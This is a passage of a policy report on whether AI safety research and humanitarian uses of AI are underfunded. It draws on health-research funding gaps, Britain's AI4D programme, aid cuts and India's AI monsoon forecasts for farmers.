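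Formal models do not settle whether safety research is underfunded either. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the laboratory moves some computing from customers to safety, most of it early. With a starting probability of 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these numbers as the consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts. The more useful result for a funder is that safety research protects more if it comes early, because the knowledge reduces every later danger. This favours spending soon, although the shortage of trained people is a reason to increase budgets gradually.

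### How much more money

Proposals for larger safety budgets vary widely. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. Congress could set the amount more sensibly by listing the models and dangers it wants CAISI to test and asking what the tests would cost.

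In 2024, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio went much further, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For the US government, a third of the 2024 total would have been about $1.3 billion, enough for more than 2,000 grants a year of the Alignment Project's average size. The project received just over 800 applications from 42 countries, and its staff shortlisted 101. Larger and more regular funding would attract more good applicants, and some of the money could go to computing, laboratories and training. But there is little evidence that safety researchers could immediately use $1.3 billion a year well, and much better evidence for an increase of tens of millions of dollars.

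## Whether humanitarian uses are underfunded

Humanitarian uses of AI, such as rain forecasts for poor farmers, get small research budgets compared with commercial uses. Nobody has measured total spending on them, so the best evidence of neglect comes from health research, where scholars have compared spending with need since the 1990s. In AI, the case for more money is strongest for adapting existing models for poor people and testing whether the models help them. In many places, though, money to deliver a tool may do more good than further research on it.

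### Health research and the burden of disease

In 1999 the Global Forum for Health Research estimated that only about 10% of the world's health research money went to the diseases behind 90% of its health problems, a disparity known as the "10/90 gap". The numbers are old and critics dispute them, but later studies have found a similar gap.

Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, compared the burden of 134 diseases with the amount of research on them. They measured burden by the years of healthy life lost to each disease in 2010, and research by the number of articles published on it from 2010 to 2014. Diseases with a greater burden in rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, caused 13% of the global burden and were the subject of 34% of the articles. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries,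 such as malaria, caused 14% of the burden and were the subject of 4% of the articles. For each year of healthy life lost, there were about ten times as many articles on the rich countries' diseases.

Most research on the diseases of poorer countries also takes place in rich countries. Rich countries devoted 3% of their articles to these diseases, but those articles made up 58% of the world's research on them. Low-income countries devoted 36% of their articles to the same diseases but produced 6% of the total. A change in the priorities of a few rich governments can therefore affect this research more than any decision by a low-income government.

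Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that public research did not concentrate on different diseases from company research, as it would if public funders were filling the gaps that companies leave. The articles that 23 large drug companies wrote or paid for had much the same balance of diseases as research in general. Those companies were involved in at most about 4% of all health articles, so their papers cannot explain the resemblance. Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) had earlier found, in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, that research across 111 conditions increased with the size of the market for treatment but not with the global burden of disease.

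The evidence on NIH is mixed. Cary Gross and colleagues reported in 1999 that differences in healthy years lost explained 39% of the differences in NIH's 1996 funding between diseases. Congress asked for a review, which recommended paying more attention to disease burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison for 29 conditions using 2006 funding in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* gives the new figure as 33%, so the link had, if anything, become weaker.

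Later studies disagree, partly because they use different measures of burden and funding. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* cites two studies that found funding rising with burden, whereas *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* reaches the opposite conclusion in its title. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, offer an explanation for a weak link. Across 46 diseases, the best predictor of funding in 2019 was funding in 2008. After they accounted for 2008 funding, neither burden nor changes in burden was a statistically significant predictor.

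None of these studies proves that the neglected diseases are underfunded. If additionality is equal, a tenfold gap in research per unit of burden is efficient only if research on the rich countries' diseases is ten times as effective at reducing burden. A difference that large seems unlikely across whole groups of diseases, but it is possible for a single one. Some diseases are hard to study because no laboratory animal catches them, or because the patients live far from any hospital that could run a trial. Others need little new research. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues give the example of childbirth complications, which have treatments that many women cannot get. The number of articles is also a crude measure of research effort, since a cheap analysis of old records and a large drug trial may each produce one.

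The STRINGS project, funded by UKRI and led by the University of Sussex, extended the comparison from health to all 17 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its *Changing Directions* combines publication and patent data with three local case studies and a global survey of people who produce or use research. UNDP's *Science, technology and innovation is not addressing world's most urgent problems* (2022) reports the project's main conclusion, that the world's research and innovation are not focused on the goals.

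That conclusion depends on which research is counted as serving each goal. STRINGS accepts that there is no single correct list, and built a tool that lets users draw up their own. STRINGS also relied on a database that covers poorer countries unevenly. A larger difficulty for AI is that research can serve a goal without mentioning it. A paper on modelling the atmosphere would probably not count as research on hunger, yet one atmospheric model now helps Indian farmers decide when to plant.

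### Public money for AI in poorer countries

No one has compared AI grants with global need in this way. The nearest figure is the 5.7% of NIH's AI projects that address health disparities, but these are mostly disparities within the United States. The alternative is to look at programmes created for poorer countries. The best documented is AI for Development (AI4D), which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. AI4D grew out of an African programme that IDRC and Sweden's aid agency began in 2020.

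The programme's size depends on which figure one quotes.

| AI4D figure | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | £38 million | Pledge |
| Programme website | C$100 million, about £56 million | Headline size over five years |
| Budget for April 2024 to March 2029 | £63.6 million | £53 million from FCDO, the rest from IDRC |
| First financial year | £7.5 million | Money spent, including £6.5 million from FCDO |

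The pledge comes from AI4D, and the last two amounts come from FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the programme's first annual review. The programme spent 12% of its budget in the first of its five years. FCDO had planned to spend about that much while projects were being set up, so the low figure does not mean that the programme failed to find good ones.

FCDO contributes an average of £10.6 million a year to AI4D. UKRI's AI budget line averages £396 million a year, about 37 times as much. Some of UKRI's money may help poor people abroad, and FCDO also pays for AI in other programmes, so the true gap between commercial and humanitarian spending is unknown.

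By March 2025, AI4D had set up or expanded 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries, and it had some presence in more than 36 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. One of its teams, in Ghana, trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquitoes' wingbeats to tell species apart, which could help health officials decide where to spray. The review counted 57 AI tools for health but only one for farming and none for education or climate resilience. FCDO explained that choosing partners for education and climate work had taken longer than expected.

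Evidence of benefits was thin at that stage. FCDO counted 1,100 people reached in the first year. A year later the development minister said that a chatbot from Jacaranda Health, a charity that AI4D supports, was helping millions of pregnant women in Kenya. FCDO's count evidently left out Jacaranda's users. Neither number measures how many women had safer pregnancies because of the tool, or how much AI4D contributed, since Jacaranda has other funders.

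Several donors coordinate their work through the AI4D Funders Collaborative, whose members include FCDO, IDRC, Germany's and Japan's development bodies, Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the charity Community Jameel. It is a forum with some joint projects, such as an £8 million centre for African languages, so adding up its members' budgets would greatly overstate what it spends. Germany also has its own programme, FAIR Forward, which supports open data and local AI skills in African and Asian countries. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and models, but this recommendation should not be counted as available money.

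FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes Britain's newest programme, which has the same name and covers weather warnings, hardier crops and new drugs. It describes three to five projects with "small, targeted catalytic funding" but gives no amount. In *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference* (2026), Jenny Chapman, then the development minister, called the programme a "modest investment". She also asked how governments could stop AI breakthroughs from being limited to the most lucrative subjects.

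### The aid cuts

Most of this money comes from aid budgets, which are shrinking. ICAI, Britain's independent aid watchdog, reports in *UK aid spending to 2029* that aid from all donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest fall on record. Britain plans to spend £8.8 billion on aid in 2027–28, 42% less than the £15.3 billion it spent in 2023. As foreign secretary, Cooper (2026) told Parliament in *Official Development Assistance Programme Allocations 2026 to 2029* that the government had cut aid to pay for defence.

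The cuts have not fallen as heavily on research. The UK government's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* promises up to £1 billion for development research by 2030. Its examples include an AI flood model that South Sudan's flood task force has adopted. AI4D's budget runs until 2029, and no published document shows a cut to it. But AI4D lost a partner when the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had helped pay for a computing project.

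It is hard to tell what will happen to AI4D next. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for digital technology in FCDO's published plans, worth £70 million over three years. FCDO has not made clear whether that line includes AI4D, which would take up about half of it.

The larger effect may be on the services that would use the research. ICAI reports that 11 longstanding partners, including Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda, will each receive only £5 million a year in British country aid by 2028–29. South Africa will receive none. AI4D has laboratories in all four countries. Britain may therefore help a university develop a tool for rural clinics while withdrawing from the health programmes that could have put it into use.

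### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

India's AI monsoon forecasts show how research and delivery work together. Farmers can lose their crop if they plant at the first rain and a long dry spell follows, but if they wait too long they lose part of the season. The India Meteorological Department forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, weeks in advance. But that date is a poor guide to when the rains will begin elsewhere, and the department's local forecasts covered only the next few days.

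Economists had already tested whether farmers would use an earlier forecast. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in 250 villages in Telangana, where the average farm covers one hectare and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain. Some villages received a forecast, some were offered insurance, and the rest served as a comparison. The forecast, from a German institute, predicted the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that it was right about 73% of the time when tested on the past fifty years.

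*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues) found that farmers who received the forecast changed their expectations of the season and then their farming decisions. This is good evidence that farmers will act on a forecast they find useful, but weaker evidence about the later AI forecasts, which used other models, covered far more of the country and came by text message.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models and one conventional model. AI models learn patterns from past weather and need far less computing power than conventional ones, which solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. In central India, most of the models predicted up to 15 days ahead with dates about two days closer to the true date than the historical average. Beyond that, most did little better than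 the average or did worse. For the AI forecasts, the team chose two models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments finance.

Beating the historical average is too easy a test, because farmers can see whether it has rained. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give an example from one region. Historical dates alone put the chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June at 9%. A farmer who has seen no lasting rain by 26 June can rule out all the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42%. The calculation is

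P(next week, given no onset yet) = P(next week) / P(no onset yet)

and the two percentages imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years.

At longer range, the AI models alone could not beat this simple reasoning, so sending out their raw forecasts might have left some farmers worse informed. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the two AI models with the historical method, giving each more weight where it had proved more reliable. They measured error with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and what happened. One week ahead, the combination's error was about 15% lower than the historical method's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted to four weeks.

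In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The non-profit Precision Development led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. The season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, but the forecasts predicted the pause.

Delivery was less successful than prediction in some places. The programme divided its territory into 28 areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven of them, the rains had begun, by the researchers' definition, before the programme sent its first message. Those farmers would have benefited from an earlier start but not from a better weather model.

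The research drew on work that others had paid for. Google and the European centre built their models to forecast weather worldwide, and India had collected 124 years of rain-gauge records. University researchers, led by a University of Chicago group, added the comparison and the combined model. No published account appears to give the programme's total cost or to divide it between research and delivery. None shows that the programme ran short of money. The ministry could use its own contacts with farmers, which a poorer government might have to build.

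By a rough calculation, such a programme could be worthwhile even if each farmer gained little. At £12.7 million a year, AI4D's average annual cost, it would cost 33 pence per farmer. If only one farmer in ten used the forecast, each user would have to gain £3.35 for the programme to break even. To match the £8 of net benefit per pound that the British government expects from public research, each would have to gain about £30.

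Whether farmers gain that much is unknown. The two papers on the 2025 forecasts report how accurate the forecasts were, but not what farmers did or earned. Aitken and colleagues also warn that one season's profits can mislead, because a farmer who expects a dry spell may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower yield and will earn less if the rain arrives on time. Aitken and colleagues would instead measure whether farmers change their decisions. That shows whether a forecast is useful to farmers, but a funder choosing between forecasts and vaccines also needs to estimate how useful it is.

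### Whether another pound would do more good

The main reason to expect high additionality is that poor users cannot pay. A company has little to gain from adapting a weather model for farmers who cannot buy the result, so the work probably would not happen without public or charitable money. Governments have long accepted this argument in medicine. In May 2026, for example, FCDO chose ten organizations for funding to develop treatments and tests "where commercial markets do not deliver" (FCDO's *New funding for Global Health Product Development Partnerships* (2026)).

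National AI strategies mostly aim at domestic growth. UKRI is expanding its AI budget while its budget for wider priorities, including food and climate resilience, shrinks. It also aims to attract £3 in private investment for each public pound, a target that would count against a programme like AI4D. In AI4D's first year, the tools it supports attracted £950,000 of further funding, or about 13 pence per pound spent, and most of that seems to have been a grant from the French embassy in Ghana. FCDO nevertheless treated the £950,000 as a success.

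A serious objection is that companies may help poor users without meaning to. Google published NeuralGCM for anyone to use, and it can run on a single laptop, according to the University of Chicago. If general models keep getting better and cheaper, a weather model or chatbot that a humanitarian funder pays for may be obsolete within two years. Masiwal and colleagues point out that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than one-week forecasts in rich ones. Free AI models could narrow that gap faster than any aid programme.

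The Indian case supports this objection only in part. The model, which was expensive to build, was free to use, but its raw long-range forecasts were not good enough. They became useful after researchers tested them against local rainfall, combined them with what farmers already knew and rewrote the messages. That adaptation costs far less than building a model, but no company had a strong reason to pay for it. The same work now has to be done elsewhere. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that the Gates Foundation is paying the Chicago group to compare models for East and West Africa. Rainfall records there are shorter, but Aitken and colleagues found that the combined forecasts lost little accuracy with fewer years of data.

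Another objection is that the shortage may lie in delivery, data or phone coverage. Suppose that *N* farmers could benefit from a forecast, a share *r* of them receive and use it, and it is worth *v* to each of those who do. Its total value is

*N* × *r* × *v*

Research raises *v* and delivery raises *r*. The table uses invented numbers, with 100 million farmers and a forecast worth £2 to each user.

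| Farmers who use the forecast | Present value | Gain if research makes it 25% better | Gain if delivery reaches another 10% of farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £40 million | £10 million | £20 million |
| 80% | £160 million | £40 million | £20 million |

If improving delivery and improving the tool cost the same, a country with poor delivery should fund delivery first, and one that already reaches most of its farmers should fund research. Aid cuts can therefore reduce the value of a research programme even if its budget stays the same. When a donor closes the services that would have used a tool, the tool reaches fewer people, so each further improvement to it does less good.

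Increasing funding too quickly could also waste money. FCDO's review lists the limited capacity of African institutions as a risk, because many donors want to work with the same small group of universities. This is a reason to increase budgets gradually and to fund training and administration as well as projects, but it doesn't show that the present amount is right.

The answer also depends on where the extra money comes from. If UKRI took it from a medical imaging project that a manufacturer would have financed anyway, adapting forecasts for poor farmers would probably be the better use. If FCDO took it from malaria research, the switch would be much harder to justify. The British government credits the malaria research it has supported with 19 new treatments and more than 1.8 million lives saved. Other funders surely contributed to that result, but no humanitarian use of AI has a comparable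 record. So even if humanitarian AI is underfunded compared with commercial AI, that is a poor reason to cut other aid.

Better data would narrow the uncertainty. Research councils do not label humanitarian projects, so nobody can add them up, and aid agencies rarely report how a project's costs split between research and delivery. Few tools have been tested in a trial with a comparison group. In September 2025 several members of the funders' collaborative launched the AI Evidence Alliance to pay for such trials in Africa and Asia. Its £2.75 million in funding (J-PAL, 2025) is about 4% of AI4D's budget. If a trial showed that a popular tool was useless and donors stopped paying for it, they could save more than £2.75 million.
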